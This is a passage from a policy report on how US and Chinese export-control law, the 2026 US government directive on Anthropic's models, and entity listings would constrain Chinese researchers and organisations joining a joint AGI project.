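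Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, BIS treats this as an export to China. If the same thing happens in London, it is a deemed re-export.

A release happens when the foreign person learns the technology by reading a document, hearing an explanation or inspecting equipment that reveals it. A tour of a data centre is usually not a release, because the outside of a server doesn't show how to make one. Giving someone the password to a controlled file requires the same permission as giving them the file. The rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not the compiled program that a computer runs.

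A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a refugee with protected status, so the rule does not cover a Chinese citizen with a green card. BIS classifies foreign persons by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It treats someone born in Shanghai who became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, and a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain as British.

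Most technical knowledge can be shared without a licence. The EAR define technology as information for developing, producing or using an item, and they generally control only the information that gives an item its controlled performance. For an AI project, the important controls cover how to make advanced chips and chipmaking machines, design powerful processors, and build some high-performance computers. A course on training language models would not teach any of these subjects. American chip companies regularly apply for licences so that their Chinese engineers can work with controlled technology.

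BIS exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement it created for AI chips in October 2022 and kept the exemption when it widened the controls a year later. However, older national security controls cover some of the same knowledge, including how to design processor cores that perform many calculations at once. A project that designed its own chips would want BIS to confirm which documents its Chinese staff could read.

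### Published work and fundamental research

Published information is outside the EAR, so anyone can discuss a public research paper or a freely downloadable model with a Chinese colleague. Authors who intend to publish a draft can also send it to Chinese co-authors or reviewers.

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share its results widely and have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial secrecy or national security. The exclusion applies even before publication, so universities can employ Chinese students without a licence for every experiment. It does not cover confidential information used in the research. If a chipmaker lends a university its manufacturing instructions, the university may need a licence before a Chinese student reads them.

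A joint AGI project would probably keep its best training methods secret, so the exclusion would not cover them. It could still cover the work of a safety team that was free to publish. If the team finds a way to detect when a model is lying and plans to publish it, the researchers can explain the method to Chinese colleagues straight away. If the project's board then orders them to keep the method secret, the exclusion no longer covers what they say about it afterwards.

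Work outside the exclusion is subject to the EAR, but it needs a licence only if BIS has a reason to control that particular information. No class of controlled information covers general methods of training language models, so an American researcher could normally explain an unpublished method to a Chinese colleague without asking BIS. The project might still choose to forbid this.

### Class 4E091, from creation to removal

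For less than two years, the EAR had a classification for trained models, 4E091, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any training after the first run. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H200s would perform that many operations in about a month, so a serious AGI project would almost certainly have exceeded the threshold.

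Exporting such weights to any country required a licence. BIS planned to approve most exports to a group of close allies and refuse most others, including those to China. The class did not cover models that anyone could download. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the class also excluded closed models trained with less computing power than would be needed to match the best open model. The effective limit would therefore have risen as open models improved.

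The controls also applied to model weights that a foreign data centre produced with controlled chips, according to the rule's text as reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A British team that trained a model in London on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Beijing, even if no American had worked on the model.

The rule was much looser for foreign staff. Perkins Coie report that the weight controls did not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job in California could therefore have worked on the weights without a licence, but could not have sent a copy to China. A researcher whom Beijing had seconded for six months might not have qualified.

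None of this had any practical effect. Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still law, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026 and, according to Holland & Knight, also removed the provision on models trained abroad.

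BIS can still restrict weights indirectly, through its rules on the chips that train them. But a project that trained its model in Texas and emailed the weights to a civilian ministry in Beijing would apparently not need a licence under any class. To stop the transfer, the government would have to use the kind of power it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

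Anthropic, an American AI company, released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 was particularly good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic had originally intended it only for government bodies and selected partners, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let its own foreign employees in the United States use the models.

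Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no further details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it claimed that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

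Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. A joint project, by contrast, would know the nationality of everyone on its staff, so it could comply without shutting down completely, although it might lose most of its researchers.

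Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted. A letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) still called the reversal partial in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with the words quoted from the letter.

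### Whether Washington could do it again

BIS's removal of 4E091 left in place the powers Lutnick had used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

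Neither power depends on 4E091, which BIS was not enforcing in June. The first comes from an Act of Congress, which BIS cannot repeal. The second is several years older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster does not describe the November changes as rescinding any other rule.

It is less certain that these powers stretch as far as the letter did. Mayer Brown point out that the government had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. It counted access over the internet as a release, contrary to BIS's earlier advice on remote use. No earlier use of the military intelligence provision had covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The restrictions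 have since ended, so the court may never have to decide the case.

These doubts would not help a joint project much, because it would have to obey a letter while waiting for a court's judgment. BIS can also issue such letters quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they don't need formal approval from the other departments that BIS consults on licence applications. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reports. He was referring to companies that ignored a voluntary scheme, created by executive order that June, under which developers show the government their models before release.

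Allied members would have reason to worry too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or contractual remedy. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access. The founders of a joint project could ask for such a guarantee before paying for an American data centre, though the United States would probably want an exception for national security.

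The US government might find it harder to control a model trained abroad. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR. Without the old provision on foreign-trained models, weights that a British team produced in London may not be subject to the EAR unless they incorporate enough American technology or software. This gives the allies a reason to train the model outside the United States, and Washington a reason to set conditions on the weights when it licenses the chips.

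### A Chinese researcher in London and California

Suppose the project hires Chen, a Chinese citizen with no permanent residency outside China, to test its models. She works in London for two years and then moves to California. Both sites use Nvidia chips and some American software.

| What Chen receives | Permission in London | Permission in California |
|---|---|---|
| Published chip manual | None | None |
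| Confidential instructions for designing or making advanced chips | Often a US licence for a deemed re-export, unless an exception for employees applies | Often a US licence for a deemed export |
| Ordinary training code | Normally none | Normally none |
| Model weights | None under any class; BIS might require a licence by letter if the EAR cover the model | None under any class; BIS might require a licence by letter |
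| Conversation with colleagues | None, unless it reveals controlled technology | None, unless it reveals controlled technology |

The exception in the second row allows a foreign employer that lawfully holds controlled technology to share it with its regular employees, if it has safeguards against diversion. One way to qualify is to have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and check her for substantial contacts with China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS counts a continuing salary from such a country as a contact. The exception might therefore work for Chen if the project hired her directly and she had few remaining ties to China, but it would be very unlikely to work for someone seconded from a Chinese ministry.

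Under British rules, Chen might need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets researchers from most countries before they work on sensitive subjects. Anyone who sent certain chip technology from London to Beijing would also need a British export licence.

In California, the employee exception would not apply. For the most common skilled-worker visas, the project would have to state on the application whether it needed an export licence to share technology with her. It probably would not need one, because as a tester she would have little use for instructions on making chips.

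If BIS sent the project a letter worded like Anthropic's, Chen and her British colleagues would lose access to the model in both cities. An American working in London would also lose access, because Anthropic's letter covered every foreign destination. A Chinese citizen with a green card could keep using the model in California.

In most of these cases, the project's own security policy would restrict Chen far more than the law. The project could refuse to show her the weights or the training code even if the law allowed her to see them. It could also give her a computer that cannot copy files. If she broke these rules, the project could dismiss her, and prosecutors could charge her if she stole trade secrets, but she would not necessarily have violated export law. American discrimination law would limit the project's policy. A ban on everyone born in China would probably be illegal, so it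 would be safer for the project to base access on people's jobs.

Security policy can't replace a legally required licence. The project would break the law if it gave Chen confidential chipmaking instructions without the required licence, even if it trusted her completely and she told nobody.

### China's limits on its own researchers

The Chinese government might be just as reluctant to let its experts take part. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that the travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the US government would detain them to gain leverage over China. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Chinese citizens who handle state secrets also need official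 approval to go abroad.

Chinese law controls technology as well. Companies need a licence to transfer technologies on an official restricted list to foreigners, including through technical cooperation. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the list, including the kind of personalised recommendation that TikTok depends on. Moving a company's staff abroad evidently doesn't exempt its technology from these rules. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with them.

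China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, resembles the American deemed-export rule, but it depends on the nationality of the person sharing the knowledge. It covers controlled items that Chinese citizens or organisations provide to foreigners. Chen might therefore need permission from Beijing to explain a controlled Chinese technique to a British colleague in London.

The Chinese government has also been tightening access to AI models. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026), it was moving towards keeping the most capable Chinese models closed and available only to approved users. It had also told Chinese users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that it said allowed American surveillance. Until then, the authorities had tolerated Chinese researchers using American models through foreign intermediaries.

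A project with Chinese staff would therefore need Beijing's cooperation as well as Washington's. Without Beijing's, Chinese researchers could learn from their colleagues but might be unable to share much in return, which would make the other members even less willing to include them.

### What researchers could take home

The case for keeping Chinese researchers out rests mainly on what they could remember. Suppose the project tries 100 ways of improving its training method and runs each on 1,000 chips for a day. The experiments use 2.4 million chip-hours, and only one succeeds. A researcher who remembers which one could repeat it in Beijing using 24,000 chip-hours, without having copied any files. This knowledge would be especially valuable in a country short of chips. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so she might not be legally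 free to keep the project's secrets.

The chip industry offers a precedent. Liang Mong-song, a senior engineer at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined its competitor Samsung, which soon caught up with TSMC in an important generation of chips. Taiwan's courts found that he had passed on trade secrets and barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung had already learned from him, and the order could not take back what he knew. He later helped lead SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as it moved to much more advanced chips. Other engineers contributed to both companies' progress, so it's impossible to say how much of it was due to him.

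However, a project can choose what its staff learn. Chen could test a model for dangerous abilities without learning which data or training methods produced it. If she worked on isolated computers, she also couldn't copy files to a personal account, as Linwei Ding did at Google. Ding, a software engineer, copied confidential files about Google's AI computers for about a year, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

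The advantage a departing researcher took with her would also shrink with time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving roughly every eight months. If a secret method halved the project's computing needs, developers elsewhere might make a similar gain within a year without it. That is less reassuring if a lead of even a few months in AGI proves decisive.

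China doesn't depend on foreign experience for good researchers either. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek authors and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. But about a quarter had spent time at American institutions, so some knowledge probably does reach China this way.

American laboratories already accept much of this risk. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. A project that banned Chinese researchers would lose a lot of talent, and some of them might go to work for a Chinese rival. The United States made this mistake in the 1950s with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It accused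 him of being a communist, held him under partial house arrest for five years and in 1955 let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

But most of those researchers chose to build careers in America, while a Chinese ministry would expect its secondee to return to Beijing with whatever she had learned. The project could make her promise not to work on advanced AI for a year after she left, but no court outside China could enforce that promise once she was home. A secondee on the testing team would know a lot about the model's weaknesses but little about how to build it. On the training team, she would eventually learn the methods the project most wanted to keep secret.

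## Which Chinese organisations could take part

A Chinese researcher who joined the project would usually come from a university, company or ministry that might also want to take part. How US law treats an organisation depends heavily on whether the US government has listed it. The several lists have different legal effects, so an organisation can have permission to buy American chips while the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

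### How the Entity List works

The Commerce Department's Entity List has the greatest effect on exports. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations are on it. A majority of the committee can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). To add an organisation, the committee needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the organisation threatens US national security or foreign policy. It doesn't have to publish those facts or hear from the organisation before listing it.

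Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence. For listed Chinese AI developers, the requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary laptop, and BIS normally refuses applications. BIS also requires a licence if the listed organisation is only the buyer or the freight forwarder, so a listed institute couldn't order servers on behalf of an unlisted one.

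Listing also restricts what people can tell the organisation. An American researcher would probably need a licence to explain an unpublished training method to a Chinese colleague who was receiving it on behalf of a listed institute, because the requirement also covers technology that BIS doesn't otherwise control.

Listing an organisation does not ban contact with it, however. Published research is outside the EAR, so Americans can attend a conference with a listed institute, read its papers and debate AI risks with its director. The institute could also help fund a joint project, as long as it received nothing that needed a licence. Since 2022, BIS has allowed companies to share some technology with listed organisations when developing technical standards, because American companies had been avoiding meetings that Huawei attended. Work on a common standard for testing AI models might qualify.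 American institutions may still be more cautious than the law requires. Berkeley Lab's *Export control considerations for entities on BIS Entity List* warns its staff that dealing with these organisations can bring political and reputational risks and extra administrative costs.

A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it, but it can't appeal a refusal through BIS's ordinary procedure, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Governments can also negotiate a removal. In November 2023 the United States removed a forensic institute belonging to China's Ministry of Public Security after Beijing agreed to act against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. The United States had listed the institute over repression in Xinjiang. But removal lifts only the extra restrictions that came with listing. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that exporters must still follow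 the rules for the item, destination and use, so exporting H200s to the institute would still require a licence.

### The Pentagon's list and military end users

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is called the 1260H list, after the section of the defence act that created it. The June 2026 edition names 188 organisations, up from about 130 a year earlier, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). The additions include Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD. The Defense Department can no longer contract directly with listed companies and, from 2027, can't buy their products through third parties, according to a Reuters report in Prothom Alo, *BYD, Baidu, Alibaba, other tech giants are aiding China's military*.

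The 1260H list doesn't ban exports, but it would bar the Pentagon from hiring Alibaba as a contractor if the Pentagon funded the American share of a joint project. The list alone would not prevent the Energy Department from doing so if it provided the funding instead.

A company can be put on this list without selling anything to the army. The Pentagon justified listing Alibaba, Baidu and BYD by citing their affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees China's technology industry. Alibaba and Baidu said there was no basis for listing them. Diplomacy may have affected the timing. The Pentagon posted a nearly identical list in February, while Trump's visit to Beijing was pending, and quickly withdrew it. It published the final version less than a month after the visit.

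BIS's military end-user rules also require a licence to send many kinds of goods to China's armed forces, its national police or anyone whose work supports military uses. BIS names some of these organisations on a Military End-User List, but exporters have to identify the rest themselves. An unlisted university could therefore count as a military end user if it developed missile guidance software.

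### Companies that listed organisations own

For years, a listed organisation could avoid some restrictions by working through a subsidiary, because BIS treated the subsidiary as a separate company. In September 2025 BIS tried to end this with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or certain sanctions lists. Ownership by organisations on the 1260H list doesn't trigger the rule.

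The rule applies to the combined stake of all listed owners. Suppose the Chinese members of a joint project set up an institute in Shanghai. A university owns 50 percent, the AI developer Zhipu, which BIS put on the Entity List in January 2025, owns 30 percent, and Alibaba owns 20 percent. Only Zhipu's stake counts, so the restrictions would not apply to the institute. If another organisation on the Entity List bought Alibaba's stake, the total would reach 50 percent and they would apply.

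The Affiliates Rule counts the whole stake held by a restricted subsidiary, not just the parent's share of it. If Zhipu owned 60 percent of a subsidiary that owned 50 percent of the institute, Zhipu's economic interest in the institute would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent. The rule would still cover the institute, because the subsidiary would itself be restricted and would own 50 percent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that control without ownership is not enough. Zhipu could own 49 percent of the institute and appoint the entire board without automatically triggering the rule, though exporters would have reason to look more closely.

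BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* describes this as an exchange in which Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. The rule's restrictions will then return unless BIS acts again. A joint project would be wise to choose partners that could pass the rule's ownership test, since the participation of any others might depend on the next US-China dispute over minerals.

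### The Beijing Academy of AI

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence seemed a natural partner for safety work. It is a non-profit institute, founded in 2018 with support from the city government and the science ministry, and it publishes many of its models. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed limits for AI systems, including that none should be able to copy itself without human approval. Its conference that June brought together the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to The Wire China.

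On 25 March 2025 BIS announced that it was adding the Academy and dozens of other organisations to the Entity List (BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025)). The committee accused the Academy and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of seeking American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The reason given in the Federal Register does not separate the Academy's actions from the company's.

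The Academy replied that it was shocked and that the decision had no factual basis (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also pointed out that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). Its reply doesn't refute the accusation, because an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the army. But the published notice gives outsiders no evidence they could use to test the accusation.

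The Wire China expected the listing to make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. The Academy could still legally attend safety meetings, and an American laboratory could still send a speaker to its conference. But the laboratory would probably need a licence to give the Academy an unpublished test for dangerous abilities. The listing therefore largely removed the Academy as a partner for confidential safety work, which a joint project would need most.

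Two months earlier, in January 2025, BIS had also listed Zhipu and nine related companies because, according to the Federal Register notice, their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu had been the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. This overlap is not very surprising, because organisations that build advanced models have the most to contribute both to safety talks and to an army.

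### Chips for companies on the Pentagon's list

Companies on the Pentagon's list have found it much easier to get permission to buy chips. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's licensing records. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) cites a BIS summary dated 11 May, which shows that companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 AI chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26 percent. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives the same totals in rounded form. Some applications for the remaining chips may still have been pending.

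The approvals covered the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table combines the chip figures from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* with the official listings.

| Organisation | Listing | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI | Entity List, March 2025 | Not eligible for case-by-case review |
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Not eligible for case-by-case review |
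| Tencent | 1260H list, January 2025 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 1260H list, June 2026 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 1260H list, June 2026 | 43,000 |

BIS also approved 4,000 chips for BYD, so companies now on the Pentagon's 1260H list received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. The committee emphasises these approvals in its release, but only Tencent was on the list when BIS made them. The Pentagon added the other three in June (Avcıoğlu 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD to list*). Even so, BIS approved more chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries than for any of the other three, so it evidently did not consider being on the list disqualifying.

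The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to J News Network. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that "very few" H200s had reached China, Shepardson and Freifeld report, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. The figures still indicate how much Washington was willing to permit. The approved chips would fill almost nine data centres with 100,000 chips each, so a Chinese partner's request for a few thousand would be small by comparison.

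### Whether a Chinese partner could be civilian

Much of the evidence on military-civil fusion comes from the Chinese army's purchases. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of the army's AI contracts from 2020 and identified 273 suppliers. Most were private companies, and only 8 percent appeared on American export control or sanctions lists. In a later study, the centre examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts disclosed no state ownership.

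These studies give good reason not to rely on a name search alone. However, they can't show what share of Chinese AI companies work for the army, because both started from army contracts and so left out every company without one.

Some scholars think that Americans exaggerate the policy's reach. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, that military-civil fusion was still more of an ambition than an achievement. Beijing was trying to overcome barriers between the army and private business, which it would hardly have needed to do if every company already did what the army wanted. The later contracts suggest that private companies now find it easier to sell to the army, so the report may be somewhat out of date, but competing for army contracts is still different from being forced to work for the army.

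Procurement records can be hard to interpret, as DeepSeek's case shows. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, and that the procurement records of the army and its suppliers mentioned it more than 150 times. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so some of those buyers may have used them without its help. Chinese military researchers have also adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, but that doesn't make Meta a supplier to the Chinese army. Evidence that DeepSeek's engineers had customised a model for a military unit would be much stronger than a mention in a procurement record.

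Tsinghua University has more direct military ties. In 2018 one of its vice-presidents wrote that the university was setting up a laboratory for military uses of AI at the request of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Tsinghua is also home to some of China's best-known AI safety researchers, including Yao. A project might reasonably work with one Tsinghua department and refuse another, though it would have to check whether they shared staff and computers.

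In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. Government backing makes the laboratory answerable to Beijing but doesn't prove that it works for the army. A project would also have to examine the investors in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of the company. If BIS put Alibaba on the Entity List, a stake of that size would not by itself bring Moonshot under the Affiliates Rule.

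No Chinese organisation could guarantee that the state would never obtain what it learned, because Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work. Requiring that guarantee would mean that no Chinese partner counted as civilian. A more practical test is whether an organisation does military work now, and whether the project's staff would notice if it started. Some organisations could probably pass this test well enough to help with safety research. Passing would not be enough for a partner that held the model weights or ran a large data centre in China, because the army could take either at any time, even if the partner had been honest.

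### How to screen a candidate

Suppose the Shanghai institute, still owned by a university, Zhipu and Alibaba, wants remote use of 500 H200s in the Netherlands and a set of unpublished safety tests. The project could screen it as follows:

1. **Identify everyone involved.** The project records the institute's Chinese and English names, its addresses and directors, the people who will use the computers, and any company that will order or forward equipment.
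2. **Search the lists.** The US government's Consolidated Screening List combines the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the main sanctions lists. The project checks the Pentagon's 1260H list separately. BIS can add names with immediate effect, so an old search of DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua is not good enough.
3. **Trace the owners.** Zhipu's 30 percent is below the limit in the Affiliates Rule, but the project must find out whether a listed organisation owns part of the university's stake. If the rule returns, an exporter who knows of a listed owner but not the size of its stake will have to find out or apply for a licence.
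4. **Look for military work.** Useful records include army procurement notices, patents, joint laboratories and papers written with military researchers. The institute should have a chance to explain what the project finds.
5. **Decide which permissions are necessary.** Five hundred H200s come to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the remote access threshold if other Chinese companies use little or nothing at the same data centre. The institute could normally receive the tests without a licence, but Zhipu could not, so the project must find out whether the institute would pass them on.
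6. **Check the intermediaries.** According to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, the House committee suspects that two companies in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smugglers, and The New York Times found largely empty offices at their addresses.
7. **Set conditions and keep checking.** The contract should forbid military work and let the project cut off access if the institute's owners, users or listing change.

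The search for military work is the least reliable part of this procedure, because secret contracts don't appear in public records. The project could ask to inspect the institute's accounts, but Chinese secrecy laws might prevent the institute from agreeing.

### An institute, a ministry or individual scientists

China could create a new institute solely for the project, with its own staff, accounts and computers and a charter that forbade military work. It would at first pass a check of its name against export-control lists, but only because it had no history. The main advantage would be that foreign inspectors could examine everything the institute did without seeing the secrets of Alibaba or Tsinghua. However, they could do little to stop its researchers from using what they had learned when they returned to their old employers.

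The Chinese government could instead designate an existing body to represent it. China takes part in ITER through an office of its science ministry. A ministry can commit public money and arrange permission for researchers to travel, which a private institute can't do alone. For safety work, the government might choose the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese institutions launched in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. The project would probably need a licence to share unpublished tests with the whole network, unless BIS had removed the Academy from the Entity List.

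Individual scientists would be the easiest to include. BIS does not automatically list the employees of a listed institute, and Yao and other Chinese scientists have served as advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. They could review test results or join a safety team, as long as they did not collect restricted technology for a listed employer. But they could not contribute a data centre or make commitments on China's behalf.

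The project could give these partners different tasks. A ministry could pay and vote on China's behalf, and scientists could join the safety team in a personal capacity. The project would need a separate institute only if China were to use large amounts of computing power or contribute its own, because inspectors would then need to see what the computers were doing.

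## What China wants from chip relief and from a joint project

Any Chinese partner in a joint project would need its government's support. Beijing is not known to have said whether it would join one, or on what terms, but its officials have often commented on the export controls. It has also restricted purchases of Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed them, so it clearly isn't just trying to get as many American chips as possible.

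### Beijing's objections to the controls

On 17 November 2026, the day after the United States announced its restrictions on remote access, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's law outside its territory. Beijing could make the same complaint about a joint project, because the project would need American permission for much of what its Chinese members did, even at a Dutch data centre that China had helped pay for.

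The commerce ministry had objected in similar terms in May 2025 to BIS's warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS had first claimed in a press release that using these chips anywhere in the world broke US law, then softened the wording. According to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025), the ministry replied that the new wording changed nothing and that Washington was interfering with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China.

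Beijing said much less about chips at the three summits of 2026. Its list of eight results from the September meeting, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue and two giant pandas but does not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found this strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), he attributes the change to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the May summit.

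Chinese negotiators may simply have decided not to ask for something they couldn't get, since the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that his side had taken security-related export controls "off the table". They still care about new restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that stopping further controls is "very important for China". The November protests fit her view. Beijing seems to want most of all to stop the controls from tightening, and it's less clear what it would give up to have the existing ones relaxed.

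### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, whose White House staff helped lead the American delegation, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect "a trap" when Washington proposes limits on a technology.

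The Chinese account gives the controls less prominence. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides had a professional and constructive exchange about AI's risks, and China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. China also stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the foreign ministry's summary, which has the same points in the same order.

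These accounts are compatible, since neither government published a transcript and the Chinese summary doesn't show how long anyone spent on each subject. The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which administers the controls (Watson, 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*), and this may also have encouraged the Chinese side to talk about chips. If Washington ever proposed a joint project, it should expect Beijing to ask about chips early, even if the plan didn't involve sending any to China.

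### What China proposes instead

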